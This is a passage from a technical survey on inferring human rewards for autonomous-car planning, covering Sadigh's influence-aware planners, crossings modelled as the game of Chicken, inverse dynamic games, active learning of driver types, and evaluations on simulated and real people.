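The curvature in h is −4 and the cross term is 3, so ∂h*/∂r = 3/4. Each metre per second that the robot slows down takes 0.75 off the driver's speed. Now let the robot also prefer 30, but add a reward for slowing the driver down:

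R_R = −½(r − 30)² − 4h

The direct term of the gradient is 30 − r, and the term from the driver's response is −4 × 0.75 = −3. The two terms cancel at r = 27, where the driver goes at 27.75. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle would leave out the −3 and stay at r = 30.

Sadigh tried this kind of reward on a simulated driver. When the reward penalised the driver's squared speed, the robot merged in front to make the driver brake. With other rewards, it straddled two lanes so that the driver moved to a third, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver went first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a driving simulator, they also moved real drivers in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

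The method infers the weights from a model in which people choose noisily, but it plans as if they will take their single most probable action. Sadigh lists a probabilistic response as a next step. The gradient also suits smooth adjustments better than discrete decisions. A pedestrian who steps out only if the risk is below 5 per cent won't change her decision because of a small change in the car's speed, unless the risk is already close to that threshold. If the search starts from a plan to brake, the gradient therefore won't show that a faster plan would make her wait.

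Sadigh also warns that this model of people "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", though she expects it to be useful in everyday driving. The person in the model adapts to the robot's plan but never tries to change it, whereas a real pedestrian may step out at a crossing to make the car change its plan.

### The crossing as a game of Chicken

We can see the difficulty by giving each side a score for each outcome, with the pedestrian's score first:

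| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −3, −3 | −2, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −2 | −50, −50 |

The pedestrian and the car each lose a little more if both hesitate than if one lets the other pass. If the car goes, the pedestrian does better by waiting, and if it yields, she does better by going. The same is true for the car. So there are two equilibria in which neither chooses at random. In one, she goes and the car yields, and in the other, the car goes and she waits.

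In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Suppose the car goes with probability q. To the pedestrian, going is worth −50q and waiting is worth −2q − 3(1 − q) = q − 3. She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, so

−50q = q − 3, and q = 3/51 = 1/17

By symmetry, she also goes with probability 1/17. On average, both wait in 256 of every 289 encounters and crash in one. Each side's average reward is about −2.9, which is worse than the reward for waiting when the other is certain to go.

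A best-response planner doesn't have to choose among these equilibria, because it assumes that the car moves first. If the car goes, the pedestrian waits and the car scores 0. If the car yields, she goes and the car scores −2. The planner therefore always goes, which is risky because it has only estimated how she will respond. If she fails to give way with probability e, going scores −50e on average, so the car should yield when e is above 4 per cent. For example, if one pedestrian in five walks out without looking, going scores −10 on average and yielding scores −2.

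The leader's advantage also depends on commitment, and a car that replans at every step isn't committed. Once the pedestrian is in the road, the car's best move is to brake and lose 2. If she knows this, she can step out first and become the leader.

If a car always yields, the pedestrian gets 0 by going and −3 by waiting, so she always goes. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* likewise argues that in cities full of driverless cars, pedestrians can cross with impunity as long as the cars have room to brake. A good way to win at Chicken is to prefer dying to swerving, but driverless cars can't behave like that.

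Recordings of such a car also reveal nothing about how much pedestrians fear a crash. Let C be the pedestrian's cost of a crash, which was 50 in the table. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, her log-odds of going are

3 − q(C + 1)

When q = 0, the crash penalty C has no effect on her choice, so she goes 95 per cent of the time whether C is 0, 50 or 100. But if the car goes once in 17 encounters and she knows it, she goes 50 per cent of the time when C is 50 and 5 per cent when C is 100. A company that collects data only with cars that always yield will therefore have millions of crossings but no evidence about C, which it needs to plan for a less cautious car. Recordings of human drivers, who don't always yield, can help provide that evidence.

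### Chicken one turn at a time

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and both sides can adjust as it unfolds. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as sequential Chicken, and *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues) sets out the rules. Two players approach an intersection along lines of squares. On every turn, they simultaneously choose to move 1 or 2 squares. They can't steer or signal, so each player learns about the other only from the other's position. Each player receives a penalty of U_time for every turn of travel, and both receive a penalty of U_crash if they collide.

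Let y and x be the number of squares each player has left. The value of a position is the value of a small game whose entries are the values of the positions that could follow:

| | Player X moves 1 | Player X moves 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player Y moves 1 | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Player Y moves 2 | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The players always move forward, so every game ends. A computer can start from the endings, where the scores are known, and work backwards.

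A simplified version with two rounds shows how this works. The second round is the game above, with both sides playing the mixed equilibrium, so it is worth −2.94 to each. If both hesitate in the first round, they lose 1 for the delay and play the second, which makes this outcome worth −3.94 instead of −3. The other scores stay the same. Each side now goes with probability 3.94/51.94, or 7.6 per cent, in the first round, compared with 5.9 per cent in the second. The chance of a crash over the whole encounter rises from 0.35 to about 0.9 per cent, because the extra round that lets the two sides settle who goes first also gives them another chance to go at once.

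The backwards calculation needs a rule for choosing among equilibria at every position. If the car expects the equilibrium in which it goes and the pedestrian expects the one in which she goes, they collide even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. Fox and colleagues propose meta-strategy convergence, which starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria. This mixture usually isn't an equilibrium itself. Each side then repeatedly best-responds to the other's past play until the strategies settle. Two rational players who both reasoned this way would reach the same answer without communicating.

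Fox and colleagues found that when a car and a pedestrian can signal only through their positions, optimal play for both must include some chance of a collision. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) presents this as a solution to the freezing robot problem. A car that plays optimally occasionally refuses to yield, and the small risk of a crash is a credible threat that persuades some pedestrians to wait.

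Predictions from such a model depend heavily on which equilibrium it uses. Suppose we raise the pedestrian's loss from a crash in the one-round game from 50 to 500 and leave the car's at 50. In the mixed equilibrium she still goes once in 17 encounters, because her probability of going has to make going and yielding equally good for the car, and the car's scores haven't changed. The car instead goes less often, once in 167 encounters. But *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* reports that in the sequential model, the side with more to lose from a crash yields more often. The sequential model's prediction is more plausible, but Nash equilibrium alone doesn't imply it.

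### Inferring several people's rewards at once

Ordinary IRL infers one person's reward function and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. This assumption fits poorly when the recordings show two drivers reacting to each other. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) defines an inverse game as the problem of finding objectives for all the players under which their observed behaviour would be, for example, a Nash equilibrium.

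The analyst has to decide what kind of solution the players reached. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) extends the maximum entropy method to three kinds. In a Pareto-efficient solution, no player could do better without another doing worse. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player fixes a whole sequence of moves at the start. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player follows a rule that responds to the situation as it develops. The feedback equilibrium is the natural choice for a crossing, where people watch each other and adjust.

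Inferring rewards in Sequential Chicken is a simple inverse game with two unknowns, the penalty for a crash (U_crash) and the penalty for each turn (U_time). Camara and colleagues fitted them to people who played the game on a grid in a laboratory. For each pair of values, they computed the optimal strategy and the probability it gave to the observed moves. Real players make moves that are never optimal, so the model also assumes that they pick a speed at random with some small probability s. As in ordinary IRL, the data determine only the ratio of U_crash to U_time, not their overall scale.

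Other inverse games leave much more undetermined. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an analyst who observes a single equilibrium without randomness learns only that neither player would gain by deviating alone. The scores for all other combinations of actions can be anything. In their example, two hunters both hunt a stag when each could have gone after a hare. This behaviour fits a game in which hunting the stag is best whatever the other does, and also a game much like Chicken, where the hunters would do well to choose differently. In the case of the always-yielding car, the recordings show only whether the pedestrian prefers going or waiting when the car yields. A crash requires at least the car to deviate from what the analyst saw, so the pedestrian's score for a crash could be anything.

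Noisy behaviour reveals more, as it does with one person. Even so, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the single-player theory recovers only an average reward for each action,

Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

where ν(b | s) is the probability that the other player does b. At the crossing, this is the average worth of stepping out, given how often cars yield now. If a new car yields less often, the average changes, and the old average doesn't show by how much.

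Freihaut and Ramponi find conditions under which the reward is identifiable up to a constant. One is that each reward is the sum of a part that depends only on one player's action and a part that depends only on the other's. Another is that the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither condition holds at a crossing. The penalty for a crash depends on both sides going, which a sum of separate parts cannot represent. Both sides also lose in a crash, so the game is not zero-sum.

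In *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, Ren and Kamgarpour (2025) study games where each player's cost is quadratic and the situation changes linearly with the players' actions, apart from random noise. They let the costs vary over time because a driver may care most about avoiding a collision when two cars are close, and about reaching the destination once they have separated. For each player at each moment, the costs that explain a given equilibrium are the solutions to a set of linear equations. If each of two cars is described by four numbers and each driver has two controls, this set has 18 equations and 46 unknowns.

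Ren and Kamgarpour's algorithm picks one solution from a set of possible costs. They prove that the distance between this solution and the one the algorithm would pick with perfect data shrinks in proportion to the error in the estimated policies, but the drivers' true costs could be elsewhere in the set. Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024), in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*, instead compute the sets of all cost parameters that would produce the observed trajectories. A cautious planner could prepare for every member of such a set.

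Cost functions inferred from an inverse game may still be useful when conditions change slightly. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) proves that, in games without constraints, predictions worsen only in proportion to the error in the cost functions and the change in the dynamics, if both are small. Experiments with real robots supported this. But the paper leaves identifiability to future work, and its proof doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing human drivers with cars that always yield.

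### Finding out who the other person is

Sadigh's first planner uses one set of weights for everybody, although some drivers would never brake for a merging car. Her second planner keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each of a few types of driver, and updates it after every action:

b_{t+1}(θ) ∝ b_t(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

where P is the noisy-rationality formula. Earlier planners did this passively, updating the belief with whatever the person happened to do. Sadigh's planner also chooses actions that make the types behave differently. It adds a bonus to the robot's reward:

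λ[H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1})] + r_R

H is the entropy of the belief, which is high when the robot is unsure and zero when it is certain. The robot predicts how each type would respond to a plan, works out how much the response would reduce the entropy, and favours plans that reduce it more. The weight λ sets how much information counts relative to safety and progress.

The two pedestrians from the last section cross equally often in the old recordings, although one gives danger twice as much weight as the other. Suppose the robot meets one of them and considers each equally likely, so that it needs 1 bit of information to identify her. Watching her once gives the robot no information if she knows that the car always yields, and an average of 0.02 bits if she knows that it yields half the time. The average is highest, at 0.12 bits, if she knows that the car never yields, which is also the most dangerous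 case.

In Sadigh's simulations, the robot nudged into the next lane, braked slightly in front of the other driver or inched into an intersection to find out whether the driver was paying attention. It went ahead if the driver reacted and backed off if not. The robot sometimes came dangerously close to the other car and sometimes collided with it, which Sadigh attributes to a reward function that didn't balance safety and progress well enough. She chose λ by trial and error, and doesn't claim to have found the best balance between gathering information and using it.

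Sadigh modelled the distracted driver by taking an attentive driver's reward weights and reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. This treats a driver who hasn't seen the other car as one who cares less about hitting it.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also has a robot learn during the interaction, and allows any relationship between the robot's goals and the person's. An inner loop estimates the person's reward from the interactions so far. An outer loop adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the robot's own reward, accounting for how the change in behaviour would alter the data and therefore the estimate. The outer gradient has the same form as Sadigh's, with an inverse curvature multiplied by a cross term. This product describes how the estimated reward changes with the robot's behaviour,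 whereas in Sadigh's method it describes how the person's action changes with the robot's plan.

Mao and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds. Each round needs a new batch of interactions, which is reasonable for a robot that works with the same person every day. A car that encounters a stranger for five seconds would have to use the algorithm to learn about pedestrians in general, and use something like Sadigh's short list of types to model that person.

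### Widening the margin when the model stops fitting

A belief over types helps only if the person resembles one of them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) deals with people whom the model doesn't describe, such as someone walking around a spill that the robot can't see. In the noisy-rationality formula, β normally measures how consistently a person chooses, but here it measures how far the robot can trust its model. If the person acts as the model predicts, β goes up and the forecast narrows. Otherwise, β goes down and the forecast spreads out, and the robot doesn't need to know why the person acted differently.

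The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement. It also gives older evidence less weight, because how well a model fits a person can change from one moment to the next.

For example, suppose the model's reward for walking straight on is 1 unit higher than for turning, and the robot considers only β = 4 and β = 0. At β = 4 she turns 1.8 per cent of the time, and at β = 0 she turns half the time. If the robot starts out 90 per cent sure of β = 4, it predicts a 7 per cent chance that she will turn. After she turns once, this rises to 38 per cent, and after a second turn to 49 per cent.

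The planner then looks for the most efficient path whose probability of collision stays below a limit, which Fisac and colleagues set at 1 per cent. They add a margin because the robot may not follow its path exactly. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the forecast, so the robot could still hit someone who behaves normally until the last moment and then does something unexpected.

*Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) tested this on a small quadcopter flying near walkers, including in a demonstration with real people. When a walker went around an unmodelled spill, the quadcopter with β fixed at a high value did not change course and came dangerously close. With β fixed at a low value it made large detours, and when it inferred β it made only a slight one. In a test where the walker headed for a goal missing from the robot's model, planning with β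 fixed at 20 led to a collision, while inferring β let the quadcopter avoid a walker who turned unexpectedly.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. This assumption is reasonable for a small drone that should keep out of people's way, but in traffic it brings back the freezing robot problem. A low β makes the problem worse, because the forecast then covers more of the road.

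Bajcsy also describes a version for people who do react. It starts from the set of all situations in which the worst possible driver could force a collision. A robot that stays out of this set is safe whatever the other driver does, but in a simulated merge onto a roundabout it gave up merging even though the other driver was making room. The new method shrinks the set when the driver's behaviour fits a model of someone who responds to the robot, and restores the full set when it doesn't. In simulation, a robot without this check collided. On recorded traffic, Bajcsy's method had fewer safety violations than the full set and wasn't overly cautious.

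This seems a better way for a car at a crossing to use an inferred reward than relying on it completely. The car can negotiate with pedestrians who behave as expected and brake for those who don't, as long as it notices the difference while it can still stop. The method can't predict that a reward fitted to human drivers will fail around a new car, but it can limit the damage when that happens.

### Whether a car should steer people

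All these planners except the one that assumes people don't react can use people's responses to benefit the car. Sadigh and colleagues see this as an opportunity for coordination. Their planner was more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles, and a car that inches forward to signal its goal may be easier to understand than one that just waits. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* argues that driverless cars may even need to maintain a credible threat of hitting pedestrians or causing them some smaller harm, because otherwise the cars could not get through busy areas.

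Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, object that best-response planning is selfish. The car considers the other driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do, and people on real roads often slow down to let others in. Bansal and colleagues propose that the car maximise

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

where α is a selfishness factor between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the car cares only about itself, and they argue that in their lane-merging task this amounts to Sadigh's method. In their simulator study, people merged sooner alongside a car with a balanced α than alongside a selfish one.

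At our crossing, whoever waits loses 2 points, so the car should go first only if α is above ½. At exactly ½ the two orders are equally good, and the car needs another way to decide who goes first. If it were raining and the pedestrian would lose 4 points by waiting, a car with α = ½ would let her go first, but a selfish car would not. Bansal and colleagues also use the joint reward to predict what the other driver will do, which assumes that the driver is as considerate as the car. A car that relies on this assumption could pull out in front of someone who does not intend to make room.

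Threatening a crash is harder to defend than nudging. In our mixed equilibrium, a car with 1,000 encounters a day would crash three or four times daily. The scores we used make a crash only 25 times as bad as waiting, which is far too low. If a crash scored −100,000 for each side, the car would go in 3 of every 100,000 encounters, and both would go in about one in a billion. But a threat that small works only if people notice it, and a pedestrian who has seen the car yield a thousand times will probably conclude that it always does.

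The car would have to carry out a milder threat much more often. If the worst that could happen to the pedestrian were a fright that lowered her reward by 5 points, the car would have to hold its speed at least half the time to make waiting worthwhile for her. It would also have to frighten pedestrians without ever hitting one, even one who hadn't seen it.

The burden also falls unequally, because in sequential Chicken the side that would suffer more from a crash gives way more often. Pedestrians would wait for cars because cars can hurt them. They may be better off on a street where cars always stop, since being able to step out with impunity, as Planetizen describes, benefits them even though it delays passengers. A car can't avoid influencing people, since they learn to step out in front of one that always brakes. But it can limit itself to influence that delays them by a few seconds,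 such as slowing early to show that it will yield or creeping forward at a speed from which it can still stop.

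## Tests on simulated people whose true reward is known

When a robot plans around a real person's inferred reward, we can't check directly whether the inference was right, because nobody can look up how many seconds of delay a pedestrian would accept to avoid a near miss. Asking her doesn't settle it either, as *Human irrationality* points out. The experimenters would have to make an assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants, and they would never find out if it was wrong.

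To test an IRL method on a simulated person, a researcher writes down a reward function, computes how someone with that reward would behave, and gives the method only the behaviour. Because the true reward is known, the researcher can then compare the inferred weights with the true ones, or measure how well a robot does when it plans with the inferred weights. A method can do badly on one test and well on the other.

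### Giving the analyst the wrong model of how people choose

Hong and colleagues ran simulations in which they controlled how wrong the analyst's model of the person was. A simulated person crosses a grid towards a goal worth θ, a number the analyst doesn't know. The grid also contains lava and a stopping place worth 1 that can be easier to reach. Three moves in ten go in an unintended direction. In one version, the person underestimates how often this happens, so she heads for the goal when someone with accurate beliefs might settle for the stopping place. An analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate will therefore tend to overestimate θ. In another version, she cares too little about later rewards, which makes her stop early.

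On three grids, the error in θ grew gradually with the gap between the walker's behaviour and the model's, and no small gap produced a huge error. For the same false belief, the error grew much faster on one grid than on the others because the belief changed the walker's behaviour more there. This link between error and behaviour is useful for a car, which can measure how far people depart from its predictions but not what they believe. Simulated Lunar Lander pilots who misjudged their engine's power, or whose training had stopped early, gave similar results.

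The simulations matter because the theorem for false beliefs gives only a very loose limit. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, the limit is 1,000 times the error in the walker's beliefs. But each test had only one unknown number, either the worth of the goal or the position of the landing pad. An analyst at our kerb has to infer at least two weights, and an error in one can make an error in the other hard to detect.

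*Human irrationality* reports much worse results. It simulates eight kinds of imperfect person, including optimists, people who overestimate their control over events, and people who plan only a few steps ahead. It places them in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each, and scores the analyst by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the analyst finally gives to the true reward, so lower is better. An analyst who ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16. Analysts who treated a biased person as noisily rational sometimes scored worse than that.

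Evidence can do this kind of harm when it makes an analyst confident of the wrong answer. In one grid, a short-sighted walker goes to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond the few steps she considers. The analyst concludes that she likes the small reward almost as much as the large one, and further recordings strengthen that conclusion. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and some of the simulated biases were extreme, so the results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues. An analyst who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

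The same researchers simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences, and this time gave the analyst the correct model of the driver. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Normalised score when planning with the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
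| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Ignoring the data would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the analyst learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. That driver merged between the same two cars whatever its preferences were. The short-sighted drivers revealed their preferences, because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

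In the last row, the inferred weights are badly wrong. A similarity of 0.35 means that the inferred and true weight vectors point about 70 degrees apart. Yet a car planning with the inferred weights still scored 0.856. Someone who looked only at the scores might think the analyst had nearly recovered the driver's preferences, and would be surprised by how the car behaved in a situation where those preferences mattered.

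A more flexible reward doesn't always make up for a wrong model of the person. We saw that IRL couldn't reproduce the simulated driver who overlooked ice. Banerjee and colleagues had given it 100 trajectories and the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones and parked cars, so neither a shortage of data nor a complicated reward caused the failure.

### A robot that provokes informative behaviour

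So far the analyst has had to take whatever behaviour came along. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, simulate a leader that chooses its own movements so as to find out what a follower wants. The leader knows that the follower's objective is one of three and begins by treating them as equally likely. For any plan, it can compute the average path ξ that each objective would produce, and the spread σ around that path. In one dimension, the distance between objectives i and j at a given moment is

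D = (ξᵢ − ξⱼ)² (1/σᵢ² + 1/σⱼ²)

The leader adds this up over the whole plan for each pair of objectives, then picks the plan whose smallest total is largest. It also prefers smooth plans, but otherwise ignores any goals of its own.

One of the two tests is a driving assistant that suggests a path and must infer whether the driver goes slower than suggested, as suggested, or faster. To see what the method favours, suppose the slow type drives 15 per cent below the suggested speed and the fast type 15 per cent above, with a random spread of 1.5 metres per second. If the assistant suggests 10 metres per second, neighbouring types differ by 1.5 metres per second, and one observation typically multiplies the odds on the right type by 1.6. At 20 metres per second, they differ by 3 metres per second, and the odds typically rise by a factor of 7.4. An assistant designed only to gain information would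 therefore suggest high speeds.

In the other test, a small rover pursues one of three others, and the leader, which controls all three, has to infer which one. The leader's best plan is to send them in different directions. Over 100 simulations, the median error in the leader's beliefs became orders of magnitude smaller with this plan than with random moves. In the driving test, the gain was clear only after the first six seconds, which may be too long for a car approaching a pedestrian. The delay was partly because the edges of the road limited what the assistant could suggest.

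These followers are also unusually easy to work with, because the leader sends each one its planned path at every step and the follower's only objective is to track some version of that path without too much effort. A pedestrian receives no plan from the car and isn't trying to follow it. Ward and colleagues also leave out collision avoidance and, as they acknowledge, the possibility that a follower might deceive the leader.

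Later papers change what the robot tries to maximise. According to *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a study of lane changes, the distance between pairs captures only part of the information gain. It ignores, for example, what the robot already believes, so a leader that maximises distance will still spend effort telling the fast driver from the others when it has almost ruled out the fast driver. *Pride and Prejudice* instead maximises the information gain itself.

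*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can pin down an unknown weight, and lets the leader trade learning against its own costs. At our kerb, if the weight on waiting is already known, one pedestrian's choice carries Fisher information about the risk weight of

risk² × p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that she crosses. That comes to 0.21 at the wide gap and 0.84 at the narrow one, so a car learns four times as much from the gap with twice the risk. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has the robot steer towards the moments when a person's next move says most about her goal. At a crossing, that moment could be when she has to either step off the kerb or stop.

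### Learning a person's reward while pursuing another goal

A car that has to get somewhere can't devote the whole encounter to learning. Mao and colleagues designed their two-loop method for a learner that infers another agent's reward while pursuing its own. Write θ_e for the weights of the other agent, which the paper calls the expert, and θ_l for a second set of weights that shapes how the learner plays. The inner loop solves

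θ_e*(θ_l) = arg min [ −Σ log π(a | s; θ_l, θ_e) + (λ/2)‖θ_e‖² ]

which means finding the weights that make the recorded interactions most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. The outer loop then looks for the θ_l that earns the learner the most real reward when both sides play the policies computed from θ_l and θ_e*(θ_l).

The learner can already observe its own reward, but Mao and colleagues still have it search over θ_l so that the two policies always come from a single game. To reduce the computation needed for the outer gradient, which contains second derivatives, their algorithm estimates it by shifting all the weights at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and using the difference between the results. Each estimate needs two new policies instead of the usual two per weight.

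They tested the method in four environments. In the crosswalk task, a robot heading north and a person heading west are on crossing paths. Each tries to reach a small circle and is penalized for a collision, and the robot is supposed to respect the person's right of way. In the particle task, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target. They try to reach it while keeping away an adversary that doesn't know which landmark it is. The third environment is a StarCraft battle in which two allies with the same reward fight a stronger enemy. In the last, an attacker tries to spread through a network of eight machines, and the defender can block one of the network's ten connections each turn.

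The comparison methods know or assume different things. One knows both rewards from the start. Another learns from demonstrations by both sides, generated with their true rewards. A third assumes that the learner and the other agent want the same thing. The last, described below as ignoring interaction, infers the other agent's reward from recordings made while the learner was still following its random initial reward. These are the average scores, with higher being better:

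| | Crosswalk, robot | Crosswalk, person | Particles, pair | Particles, adversary | StarCraft | Network, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards known | −20.22 | −12.98 | 5.03 | −18.91 | 19.01 | −16.96 |
| Demonstrations from both sides | −20.63 | −13.52 | 5.12 | −20.37 | 18.89 | −17.08 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | −21.09 | −13.16 | 4.84 | −19.53 | 18.87 | −17.38 |
| Goals assumed identical | −54.20 | −38.09 | 7.59 | −13.05 | 18.94 | −21.68 |
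| Interaction ignored | −101.45 | −41.40 | 13.09 | −22.19 | 17.56 | −20.13 |

At the crosswalk, the new method scores within a point of the robot that was given both rewards, a gap smaller than the variation between the method's ten runs. Assuming identical goals works in StarCraft, where the allies share a reward, but fails at the crosswalk, where the two agents are going to different places.

The crosswalk result is less impressive than the gap between −21 and −101 suggests. The lowest-scoring method used recordings of a person dealing with a robot that moved more or less at random, and few engineers would collect data that way. Mao and colleagues don't test the obvious rival, a best-response planner like Sadigh's that uses a reward fitted to sensible recordings. Low collision rates can also be misleading. At the start of training, the person and robot rarely collided because both were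 wandering about. Collisions became more common once they headed for their goals, then declined as the learned rewards improved.

In the particle task, the pair earns 5.03 when the learner knows both rewards, 7.59 when it assumes identical goals, and 13.09 when it ignores interaction. Mao and colleagues treat 5.03 as the best achievable result and count the other two methods as failures because they don't converge to it, even though they get the highest scores.

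The way they compute the scores seems to explain this. After each round they compute policies for both sides from the rewards learned so far, let those policies play each other, and score the outcome with the true rewards. So in this test the learner plays only against its own model of the adversary, which is a weaker opponent than the real adversary if the model underestimates it.

We can check this with the reward formulas in the paper's appendix. The pair's reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the distance of whichever partner is nearer. The adversary's reward is minus its distance from its own target. If that is the same landmark, as the description of the task implies, adding the two scores leaves only the nearer partner's distance, with a minus sign. Totalled over a game, the distances are:

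| | Pair's distance | Adversary's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards known | 13.9 | 18.9 |
| Goals assumed identical | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| Interaction ignored | 9.1 | 22.2 |

When the learner ignores interaction, the modelled adversary strays further from the target and the pair gets closer to it, perhaps because this adversary is worse at exploiting what the pair's movements reveal. When the learner assumes identical goals, both sides get closer to the target and score better than when all the rewards are known. The scores with known rewards are therefore not an upper limit. When each side pursues only its own reward, both can do worse than necessary. In our game of Chicken, for example, each side loses 2.9 points at the mixed equilibrium but would lose 1 if they took turns.

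Scoring a robot against its own model of a person could hide a dangerous mistake at a real crossing. Suppose a car's model predicts that pedestrians always wait. The car always goes, and it scores a perfect 0 against the modelled pedestrian. Among the pedestrians from the last section, one in five of whom walk out without looking, it scores −10. A fairer test would keep the robot's learned policy fixed and run it with a simulated person who acts on her true reward.

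Mao and colleagues also don't compare the inferred weights with the true ones. Their scores are good evidence that the learned policies together behave much like the true ones in the training environments. But predicting behavior in a new environment would require the right reward, and nobody has checked whether the inferred reward is right.

Another doubt concerns the formula behind the inner loop's gradient, which adds the two sides' rewards together and gives each pair of moves a probability proportional to the exponential of the sum. In our game of Chicken, the pedestrian and the car would each go first 49.5 per cent of the time, both would hesitate 1 per cent of the time, and they would almost never crash. The formula therefore treats them as a well-coordinated team that has already solved the problem of deciding who goes first. The experiments use a separate multi-agent learning algorithm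 to compute the policies, so it is hard to tell how much the formula affects the scores.

### Simulated people who fit the model too well

In most of these tests, the simulated person comes from the same family of models that the method fits. Ward and colleagues' follower always has one of the three objectives on the leader's list. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated drivers choose what to notice using the same formula that the researchers then fit. The cars around them replay recorded paths, so they never react. Success shows that the method can recover a reward or a bias when its assumptions hold. These tests are worthwhile because a method that failed them would be no use, but people on a street may not satisfy the assumptions.

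Tests that deliberately misspecify the model still keep the simulated person close to it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the analyst may be wrong about how randomly the person chooses, which only rescales the inferred reward, and the person may be slightly wrong about the goal. But the person must still act, in every environment, exactly as a noisily rational person would for some reward close to the true one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical to assume that the demonstrator belongs to the class of policies being fitted.

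Simulated people also tend not to change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes a fixed policy. Even Hong and colleagues' half-trained pilots don't improve while they are being observed, whereas pedestrians will be learning about driverless cars in the recordings used to model them. They will also be guessing the car's goal. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, warn that methods often assume one side already has complete information about the other, which can bias the estimates and make coordination fail. In their method, each side models how the other is learning.

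Taking the simulated people from a different source can make a test harder. In *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) start with games of Chicken whose true scores they know, then move to an intersection without signals in the traffic simulator SUMO. They fit one model in which each side repeatedly makes a noisy best response to the other's last move. They also fit a correlated equilibrium, in which both sides act on a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, and neither gains by disobeying it.

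With the scores from our game of Chicken, a correlated equilibrium with a shared signal could prevent crashes entirely. Under the other model, with β = 1, both sides go at once in about 24 per cent of turns. If both have just waited, each expects the other to wait again, so both usually go. An analyst who saw hardly any crashes would therefore have to infer very different scores under the two models.

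The drivers in SUMO follow the simulator's own rules, which don't contain a reward function to recover. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues can therefore check only whether the inferred scores reproduce the pattern of who yields and who proceeds, and tests on real drivers have the same limit. The comparison can still reveal a model that fits badly.

A researcher can still give simulated people a known reward and deliberately make them behave in ways that violate the model's assumptions, as we did when we supposed that one pedestrian in five walks out without looking. But we made up that figure, and someone has to watch real people cross to find out how many don't look.

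## Experiments with people in driving simulators and laboratory crossings

In a simulator or laboratory, researchers can control how a robot behaves around a person, which avoids the confusion between cause and effect in recorded traffic. If they vary the robot's behaviour in a random order, a consistent difference in what people do must come from the robot. They still can't directly observe what a participant wants, but they can award points for particular outcomes, or check only whether people respond as a planner predicted.

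### One driver's reward, tested on ten others

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) tested whether the best-response planner could get real drivers to move in a chosen direction. Sadigh gives the details in her thesis. She recruited ten people who had driven for at least two years and had them drive a car with a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. The robot car predicted all ten drivers' actions using the same reward function, learned from one driver's demonstrations.

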